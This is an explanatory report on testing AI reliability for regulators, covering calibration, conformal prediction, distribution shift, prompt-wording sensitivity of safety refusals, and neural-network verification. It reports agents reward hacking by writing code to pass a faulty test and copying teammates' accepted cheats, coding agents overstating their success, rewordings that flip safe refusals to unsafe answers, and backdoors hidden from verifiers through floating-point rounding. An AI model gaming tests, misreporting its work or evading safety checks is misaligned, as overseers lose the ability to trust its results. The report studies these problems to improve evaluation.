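The calibration error depends on where the engineer draws the bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin. Suppose the middle bin holds two sets of 150 complaints. The router gave one set 75% confidence and got 80% of it right, and gave the other 85% confidence and got 60% right. Together they still average 80% confidence and 70% accuracy. Putting them in separate bins gives gaps of 0.05 and 0.25 and raises the calibration error from 0.045 to 0.06, although the router is the same.

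Very narrow bins exaggerate the calibration error because each holds few cases. If a perfectly calibrated router gives 80% confidence to ten complaints, it will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. A regulator should fix the bins before the test so that the applicant cannot afterwards pick the ones that give the lowest error.

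A low calibration error also doesn't mean the stated confidence is useful. The router in the table is right on 79% of complaints overall. If its developer replaced every stated confidence with 79%, the calibration error would fall to zero, but staff could no longer tell a doubtful answer from a safe one. The Brier score would reflect this loss, worsening from 0.144 to 0.166.

Developers can by accident produce forecasts that are well calibrated but don't help predict which runs will succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on simulated household chores. They then rescaled its stated confidence to match its past results, a standard repair. This cut the calibration error from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but only because it turned almost every forecast into the same number. The agent's AUROC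 was 0.498, no better than guessing which runs would succeed.

### Conformal prediction

A system can also express doubt by naming several possible answers. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how many to name, so that the true answer is among them at a rate that the developer promises in advance. For the router and a promised rate of 90%, it works like this:

1. The engineer sets aside 999 complaints that played no part in training and for which staff have confirmed the correct department.
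2. She gives each one an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct department.
3. She sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 900th as the cut-off. In general its position is (n + 1) times the promised rate, rounded up, where n is the number of complaints set aside. Suppose the cut-off is 0.85.
4. For each new complaint, the software names every department to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. If billing gets 0.62, deliveries 0.27 and the others less than 0.15, the output is "billing or deliveries".

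If the new complaint is like the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when they are all ranked by score, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 900. The promise therefore holds however the model works, and even if the model is poor. But with a poor model, it holds because the list includes four or five departments every time, so an applicant should report the average number of departments listed as well as the coverage, meaning how often the list includes the correct one.

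"Like the old ones" here means exchangeable, which requires every order of the 1,000 complaints to be equally likely, so nothing sets the new one apart. A product recall breaks this assumption because the complaints after it differ as a group from those before it. Agents break it in ordinary use because, as Lin and colleagues note, each of an agent's steps depends on its earlier ones.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% guarantee applies only to the average across all complaints. Suppose that 900 of the next 1,000 complaints come from fluent writers and 100 from people using translation software. The router could name the right department for 846 of the first group (94%) and only 54 of the second (54%) and still meet the guarantee. The engineer can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each group, but she has to know in advance which groups matter and collect enough complaints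 from each.

The average can also mislead the operator about the complaints that nobody checks. Staff will want to accept the software's answer without checking it when it names only one department, and to check the rest by hand. If it names one department for 600 of the 1,000 complaints and all 100 of its misses are among those, it is right on only 83% of them. The applicant should therefore report accuracy for that group separately.

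### What training does to a model's confidence

Language models are often fairly well calibrated after pretraining but much less so by the time the public uses them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A model's confidence in an answer option was the probability it gave that option.

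| Model | Calibration error before tuning | After tuning, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the calibration error by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy improved by less than five points. In all three families, the smaller model was worse calibrated than the larger one after tuning. This is one more reason not to presume that small models are predictable, although three pairs is a small sample.

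The models were also more confident in answers presented as their own. Their average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher than when the researchers presented the same answers as the user's, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Developers can improve calibration with little effort by asking the model to judge its own answer as if a user had written it. A regulator should check that the model is asked for its confidence in the same way in the product as in the test.

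Overconfidence seems to come largely from what developers reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that, among small models trained under different reward schemes, those rewarded only for correct answers became the most overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning after reinforcement learning can restore calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another training method that improved calibration on 16 benchmarks. Since developers have several ways to correct overconfidence, a regulator can reasonably expect an applicant to use one.

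The regulator will have to ask for the calibration figures, though. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI had published some for GPT-4.

An applicant also has to define confidence. It could mean the model's internal probabilities, a percentage in the model's written answer, or behaviour such as hedging and refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another. Chatbot users see only the text, so well-calibrated internal probabilities don't help them unless the product displays those probabilities or acts on them.

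### Long answers and agents

Confidence has a clear meaning for a routing decision, which is either right or wrong, but not for a two-page summary of a medical file. Many different summaries would be acceptable, so there is no single text whose probability an engineer could measure, and a summary with one wrong date among forty facts can't be scored as simply right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard this as an open research problem. A developer could split the summary into separate claims and check each one, but that would miss omissions, which may be the most harmful errors.

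Calibration is even harder to measure for agents, because several different actions may be sensible at any point in a long task and often no single one can be marked as correct. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore proposes judging confidence only against the final outcome. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) observes that existing methods typically assess only the agent's last action, although the mistake may have come much earlier.

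An agent can be well calibrated on every step and still be poorly calibrated on the whole task. Suppose a task needs two steps to succeed, and the agent correctly gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of completing the task. But if both steps depend on the same password still working, they succeed or fail together, and the true chance is 50%. If one step works only with the old password and the other only with the new one, the true chance is zero. Lin and colleagues use a similar example with a coin to show that an engineer needs to know how the steps depend on each other as well as how likely each is to succeed.

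They also asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the task. On 300 questions that required looking up several articles, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024 (71.7% against 65.7%), but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125). Qwen's overall error doesn't show that it underestimated its chances by 17 points at the first step and overestimated them by 32 at the sixth, although only 15 runs got that far.

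The household tests, which ran for up to 50 steps, confirmed the drift. Over the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance of success by 42 points on average and Llama-3.1-8B by 83. The number of steps taken distinguished successes from failures better than either agent's stated confidence did, because long runs usually fail. For Llama, step count had an AUROC of 0.768 and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, so the agent tended to be more confident in runs that failed. An applicant who offers an agent's confidence as a safeguard should have to show that it predicts success better than a simple measure such as step count.

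Larger commercial models have also been poor judges of their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second agent using the same model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked. The average estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, but the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

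Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced the calibration error, from 0.42 to 0.30 for the GPT model. Rescaling its estimates cut the error to 0.01 but made it no easier to tell working code from broken code. Forecasts were also unreliable when the models agreed. Before the work began, all three made the same forecast for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those forecasts were right.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests one reason for the overconfidence. The coding agent in that study worked on tasks in business software and almost always reported success. The software returned an error message when the agent's code was faulty but not when the agent made a bad business decision, so the agent could assume it had done a task properly because its code ran.

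These models are about a year behind the current ones, and newer agents may assess themselves more accurately. Until developers show that they do, an external predictor is the safer choice. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) shows that such a predictor can forecast success on unseen programming tasks from features of the model, the surrounding software and the task. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) warns that trained predictors can go out of date as agents, tools and environments change, so the applicant would have to retest the predictor after each change.

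### Testing other places, times and conditions

A calibration figure applies to the conditions under which the system was tested. Distribution shift is any difference between those conditions and the ones in which people use the system. An applicant can estimate its effect by keeping all the system's settings fixed, deliberately changing the test conditions, and measuring errors and calibration again.

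The developer can test the router most realistically by holding back all complaints from certain offices and periods. If the company has 12 regional offices, the developer can build the router on complaints from nine and test it on the other three. Choosing test complaints at random from all 12 would be easier, but each office's product names and habits would then appear in both sets, and the router would look steadier than it is. For the same reason, the developer should test the router on complaints from a later period, for example by building it on those up to June and testing it on those from July to September.

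The applicant should report the result for the worst office as well as the average, since a new office could resemble either. It should also say how many offices it tested, because even ten thousand complaints from three offices are evidence about only those three.

Damaged inputs need their own test. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose one for a car's automatic braking camera, with separate trials for glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. They weight the failure rate in each condition by how often the car will encounter it.

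Suppose the router misroutes 5% of clean complaints, 8% of those with typing errors and 30% of those that break off mid-sentence. If these groups make up 78%, 20% and 2% of all complaints, the overall misrouting rate is 0.78 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 6.1%. The shares are forecasts too, so the total will be wrong if a faulty web form starts cutting off every complaint.

### Small changes in wording

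Levy and Perl write that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after minor changes to the prompt. They cite Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), who measured something slightly different in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

Stanovsky and colleagues chose 160 dangerous requests, ten in each of 16 categories, from an existing safety test. They wrote each request in 20 formats that changed details such as capital letters, punctuation or the opening instruction but kept the meaning. They sent every version to 11 models with about 4 to 70 billion parameters and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each of the 35,200 responses was a proper refusal. For most of the models, the safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst formats. The largest difference was 20 points, for Mixtral 8x7B.

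The 5 to 20% figure is the spread of an average score, and the share of requests on which a model switches between refusing and complying can be much larger. Suppose a model receives the same ten requests in two formats and refuses nine in each, but complies with a different one each time. Its score is 90% in both formats, so the spread is zero, yet it has switched on two of the ten requests. Quoting "5 to 20%" as a switching rate is therefore more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

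Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, came closer to measuring the switching itself. They wrote 370 harmful requests in five ways: the standard wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. They sent all the versions to five models from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model, 5 to 13% of the requests it handled safely in the standard wording got an unsafe answer in at least one other version. Rewording also made the models refuse 6 to 18% of the harmless requests in a separate set.

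No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model. On average, testing one wording revealed about 53% of the requests that drew an unsafe response in at least one of the five wordings, and it took about three wordings to reveal 85%. The researchers also sent the standard wording to two of the models five times, with randomness at its minimum, and no safety judgement changed. An applicant who repeats the same prompts and gets the same results has therefore shown very little about how the model will respond to a customer who phrases things differently.

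Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should not approve AI on the basis of such tests. They contrast these tests with crash tests for cars. If a car survives a crash at 100 km/h, an engineer can expect it to survive one at a lower speed, because physics explains how speed affects a crash. No comparable theory explains which changes to a prompt affect a language model's behaviour. The researchers would instead require human oversight for high-risk uses and clear warnings for the rest.

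Their objection is convincing against anyone who extends a test result to conditions the test did not sample. It is weaker against a claim limited to a narrow domain, where the applicant can sample real inputs and does not need a theory of how they vary. The router's developer could take 500 real complaints, have people reword each one in five ways, and report the share of complaints that the router sends to a different department after at least one rewording.

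### Knowing when not to answer

A system can cope with some shifts by declining to answer. The operator sets a minimum confidence and passes everything below it to a person. For the router with a calibration error of 0.045, the choice looks like this:

| Minimum confidence | Complaints routed automatically | Share of those routed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 94% |
| 75% | 800 | 85% |
| None | 1,000 | 79% |

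An applicant should report both columns, because a developer can make almost any system look accurate by having it answer only the easiest cases. Stopping can also do harm, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started.

The confidence minimum has to work after conditions change as well as before. Suppose that at a new office the router still gives 95% confidence to half the complaints but gets only 80% of them right. These complaints all pass the 90% minimum, so the router still decides them automatically, and the error rate among automatic decisions rises from 6% to 20%. The applicant should test the minimum on data from the offices and months it held back, without adjusting the minimum to fit the results.

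The router's detector for complaints outside its domain is a second safeguard, because it does not rely on the model's confidence. Levy and Perl want such a monitor in safety-critical systems, so that a car, for example, switches to a safe manoeuvre when the weather is outside its certified conditions. A test of the detector needs to measure the share of outside inputs that it catches and the share of valid inputs that it wrongly stops. The outside inputs should include kinds that the developer did not use when building the detector, because one trained to catch complaints in French may miss a complaint sent as a photograph of a letter.

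### Agents that see other agents cheat

All of these tests examine one system at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) shows how much this can matter. In 17 experiments, he gave about 20,000 agents programming problems in which one visible test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. He instructed them not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test required.

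Vaid tested agents built on the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Of those that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

Although an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. They may have done so partly because the record showed them a method that works. A warning from an honest teammate was much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record marked it as accepted.

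A single sentence in the instructions could also change the behaviour of agents working alone. When Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated, without having seen anyone else's work. Of the 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given this sentence, 4 cheated. A low failure rate in a test of one agent may therefore depend on a detail of the instructions that the applicant did not think to report.

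The habit did not always last. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

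The 94% shows that a failure rate measured on isolated agents can be wrong by a factor of more than ten once the agents see each other's work. It does not predict how often deployed teams cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat himself in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

Suppose a regulator accepts a cheating rate of up to 10%, and an applicant honestly reports 7% for agents working alone. In a team, let q be the share of agents that see an accepted cheat. If the other agents see only honest work, the overall rate is:

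0.04 × (1 − q) + 0.94 × q

This passes 10% once q exceeds about 0.067, or one agent in 15. Each new cheat the system accepts can then raise q further, so the rate may keep climbing after the test ends. Because the agents' failures are not independent, testing more agents in isolation would not reveal the problem.

A certificate that an agent earns when tested alone should therefore apply only when it works alone. To use the agent in a team, the company should test a team of the same size with the same shared record, including runs in which the tester plants an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see the graded work of others, and that systems mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The complaint router doesn't need these tests as long as it sees one complaint at a time. If the company starts showing it earlier routing decisions as examples, the company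 should test it again with some wrong decisions included.

### Numbers to ask for, and shifts that no test covers

The regulator could ask an applicant for these figures, with pass marks that it sets before seeing any results:

| Figure | How the applicant should report it |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | In bins fixed beforehand, showing whether each gap is over- or underconfidence |
| AUROC and Brier score | Next to the scores of a simple rule, such as a constant forecast or a step count |
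| Coverage of conformal sets | For each important group of users, with the average number of answers named |
| Error rate at unseen sites and in later periods | Average and worst, with the number of sites and months |
| Switching rate | The share of cases in which any of the listed rewordings changes the result |
| Error rate after abstention | With the share of cases passed to a person and the minimum confidence unchanged |
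| Detector performance | Outside inputs caught and valid inputs wrongly stopped |
| Failure rate in a team | With a planted failure in view, if the system will see other agents' work |

The router's developer could produce most of these in a few weeks from complaints it already has. The developer of a general-purpose model could produce them only for particular uses, because many of the model's other answers have no agreed standard of correctness.

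Good calibration and stability figures would not rule out very rare failures or backdoors whose trigger the tester does not know. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Some shifts can't be included in any test set because they have not happened yet. The company may launch a product that no past complaint mentions, or a new law may create complaints that belong to none of the five departments. Customers also adapt to the router once it is in use. If they discover that the word "solicitor" gets a faster reply, they will start using it in complaints about late parcels, and the word will no longer identify legal disputes.

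## Proving the behaviour of small networks

However many complaints a developer tests, an untested one could still set off a rare failure or a backdoor. Formal verification can remove that doubt, because it is a mathematical proof about every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The engineer starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do:

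for every input x in D, the output f(x) meets condition P

For a network that controls a pump, D could be every set of sensor readings in which the tank is more than 90% full, and P could be "the pump is off". A program called a verifier then either proves the statement, finds an input for which it is false (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

### A proof with two units

Verifiers work best on networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs, passes on the total if it is positive and turns it to zero if it is negative:

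ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Consider a network with two of these units and two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is never negative. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest possible value at each point in the network:

1. x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit's output does too.
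2. x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
3. y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

The statement is true, but this calculation can't prove it because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they were unrelated. For y to reach −1, the first unit would have to output 0 while the second outputs 1. The first outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second outputs 1 only when x1 is 1, so this can't happen.

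Carrying limits through a network like this is known as bound propagation, and better versions keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Since x1 + x2 is never negative, the first unit simply outputs x1 + x2. The second unit's output never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, where z is x1 − x2. This gives:

y ≥ x1 + x2 − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + 3·x2 − 1)/2 ≥ −1/2

The lower limit has improved from −1 to −1/2, which is still not enough. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that loose bounds can lead to "stupid mistakes" but adds that the approach works well in practice.

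The engineer can finish the proof by splitting it on the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 is at least x2, the second unit outputs x1 − x2, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2.
- If x1 is less than x2, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x1 + x2.

Neither expression can be negative, and the two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Branch and bound does this automatically. The verifier calculates bounds, and if they are too loose, it picks a unit whose sign is still undecided, splits the problem in two and repeats the calculation on each half. The first unit above needed no split because its total never changes sign. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 can produce about a billion cases and 300 about 2 × 10^90. A verifier is fast only when its bounds are tight enough to settle most branches early.

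### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The classic example of verification is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn away from other aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both. It scores each of five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

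*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Earlier verifiers had worked only on very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
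| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 disproved | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
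| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Disproved | 11 hours |

They proved three more properties, each for a single network, in 6 to 50 hours. Their verifier saved time by letting units temporarily violate the ReLU rule and then repairing them, and it split on a unit only after five repairs had failed. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds often made further splits unnecessary.

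The last counterexample in the table revealed a real disagreement with the original lookup table, and the developers planned to fix this by retraining. The 35 failures of the other disproved property were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. Only people who understood the aircraft could recognise that the specification was wrong in that case.

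Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. For problems of this kind, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a network. A single ReLU can calculate whether at least one of three conditions q1, q2 and q3 is true (1) or all are false (0):

1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

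An engineer can combine many such units into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every such puzzle quickly. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't set a maximum size for the networks people actually build.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on the same problems with fixed time limits. Three of the tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those that had timed out in 2017, with at most 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. Part of the gain comes from faster computers, especially graphics chips.

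The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with either a proof or a counterexample. A third of the problems involved one type of tiny sentence classifier, and the share falls to 91% without them. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on a range of networks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
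| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The same, with changes of several sizes | 36 of 45, none proved |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same, with small changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

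These shares show that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled all of the VGG16 problems and only slightly more than three-fifths of the vision transformer problems. The shares are not the odds that a new applicant would succeed, because the people who propose the problems often remove the easiest ones or choose problems to fit the time limit. Levy and Perl put the practical limit for formal methods at "a few thousand neurons", which is now too low for proofs of this kind. Calculating the exact share of inputs that fail is harder, and they report that it is still limited to networks about the size of ACAS Xu's.

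Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. The organisers could not easily tell whether these proofs were sound, because the people who set the problems had already removed those with known counterexamples. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. A regulator should want this too, and until then could require two independently written verifiers to agree.

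Developers can train a network so that its behaviour is easier to prove, but it then makes more errors. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to tolerate a change of about 0.8% in the brightness of every pixel, labelled 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and the winning verifier could prove that 66.0% would keep their correct label after any such change. At a tolerance of about 3%, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. An applicant might therefore have to choose between accuracy and provability, and a less accurate network could do more harm.

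### Language models and proofs written by AI

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Once a verifier has determined the sign of a ReLU's input, it can treat the unit as linear. But a transformer's attention mechanism, which sets how much each token influences the others, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Splitting such a product into cases tightens the bounds but never makes it linear. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still underexplored.

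Some researchers are trying to extend verification to real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works towards proofs about the internal parts of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, two small, old models, but only for inputs close to a chosen sentence. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads a verifier's work over many processors, using the same techniques that developers use for large models. More processors help supply the memory needed to calculate bounds, but they can't keep up with the number of cases, which can double with each extra undecided unit and so grow 1,024-fold with ten.

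A proof about every possible prompt is much further away, because even short prompts are too numerous to try one by one. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, proofs become practical only if the permitted prompts follow a pattern that a short set of rules can describe. Prompts from a form with four drop-down menus meet that condition, unlike free text typed by customers.

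AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks, so they may have moved these limits. They have made verifiers much easier to write. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to build vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. But it rarely succeeded where the winner failed, and it used the same family of methods.

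There are two reasons to expect AI-written proofs to help less with trained networks than with ordinary mathematics. First, a famous theorem may have a short proof that a prover can find, whereas a statement about a trained network may be true only because of millions of numerical details. Second, the statement may be false. The 2026 competition tested the ACAS Xu networks on 50 new monotonicity properties, which require an output to move in a consistent direction as an input rises. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50, so better provers would not have helped. Future AI systems may still find shorter proofs or design networks that are easier to analyse, so a regulator should review any limit based on present verifiers.

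### Harms that nobody can write as a formula

A verifier needs a condition that a computer can evaluate, and most harms that AI rules address can't yet be written as one. An engineer can write "the score for 'clear of conflict' is below this number", but nobody has a formula for "this answer deceives the user" or "this text would help someone make a weapon". A second model could judge the answers, but the proof would then be about what that model accepts.

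The sentence classifiers in the competition show how much of a harm a formula can leave out. One set of problems involves questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and another involves medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden units then classifies. To write the specification, the researchers collected paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all their lists. The winner proved that the classifier gets every point right in 418 boxes, and found an error in each of the other 662.

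Even a successful proof here covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase might fall outside the box. A counterexample can also make the classifier seem less reliable than it is, because some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

A partial specification is still useful. The ten ACAS Xu properties don't define good flying, but breaking one may reveal a serious fault, so it is fair to use proofs of them as evidence. Such proofs are a weaker reason to grant an exemption, because its justification has to account for every harm that the lifted duties address. The applicant would have to show that the proved properties leave out no serious harm, which a mathematical proof can't establish.

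### Small changes and new situations

Many of the properties in the competition concern local robustness, meaning that a small change to one particular input doesn't change the answer. In one set of problems, researchers checked whether an image classifier would still recognise an object after a camera moved by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner settled 99 of the 100 problems. A robot's camera will move much further than that and see rooms that weren't in any dataset. A proof about tiny changes therefore gives little protection against the new offices and products that worry an operator.

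Some proofs are broader. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of the sky, and another set of 12 problems covers every state that a simple controller can reach within fixed limits. The winner proved six of these problems and disproved the other six, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness around every input at once by comparing two copies of a network, which doubles the number of units, and succeeded only on small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) continues this work with more efficient bounds.

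A third approach uses a second network to describe a realistic change to the input. In one set of 72 problems, a generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks that another network still classifies them correctly. Several tools settled all 72. The result is closer to real use than a proof about pixel noise, but it holds only for the slants that the generator can produce.

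### Exact numbers and real computers

Most proofs treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 16,777,217 and drops the 1. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Chips that do many sums in parallel may change the order of operations from one run to the next.

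Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these differences can change more than the last decimal place. They built networks with backdoors that respond to the computer running the network, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the backdoors. The proof of good behaviour is correct for the exact formula, but the installed network behaves differently.

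Even without an attacker, rounding can break a property that the proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

Several replies together answer much of this objection for small networks. If someone can bound the rounding error, an applicant can deal with ordinary rounding by proving that a score clears its limit by more than that bound. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known bound. Researchers are also developing proofs about rounded arithmetic itself, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Verifiers that analyse the actual program code are the most direct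 answer, but they don't yet scale well to large networks.

### One part of a larger system

A network can pass all its tests and still be part of an unsafe system. Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single piece of advice, but in flight the network gives new advice every second as both aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the whole sequence of advice. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns immediately and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

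They started from the situations they wanted to rule out, in which two aircraft at the same height are within 500 feet of each other. From each one, they worked backwards a second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart. To make this practical, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a limited set of values. They then made the rounding finer until they found cases in which the original networks also let the aircraft get too close.

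The network can therefore obey its rule for an intruder directly ahead and still contribute to a collision. Engineers can reply that they should verify the whole system. Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe under tighter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites similar proofs for related networks. The paper also describes a design that pairs a network with a provably correct lookup table. These approaches work because physics describes how an aircraft turns.

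### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to make proof the basis of safety for much more powerful AI. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The verifier could prove an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of proving that no harm will occur.

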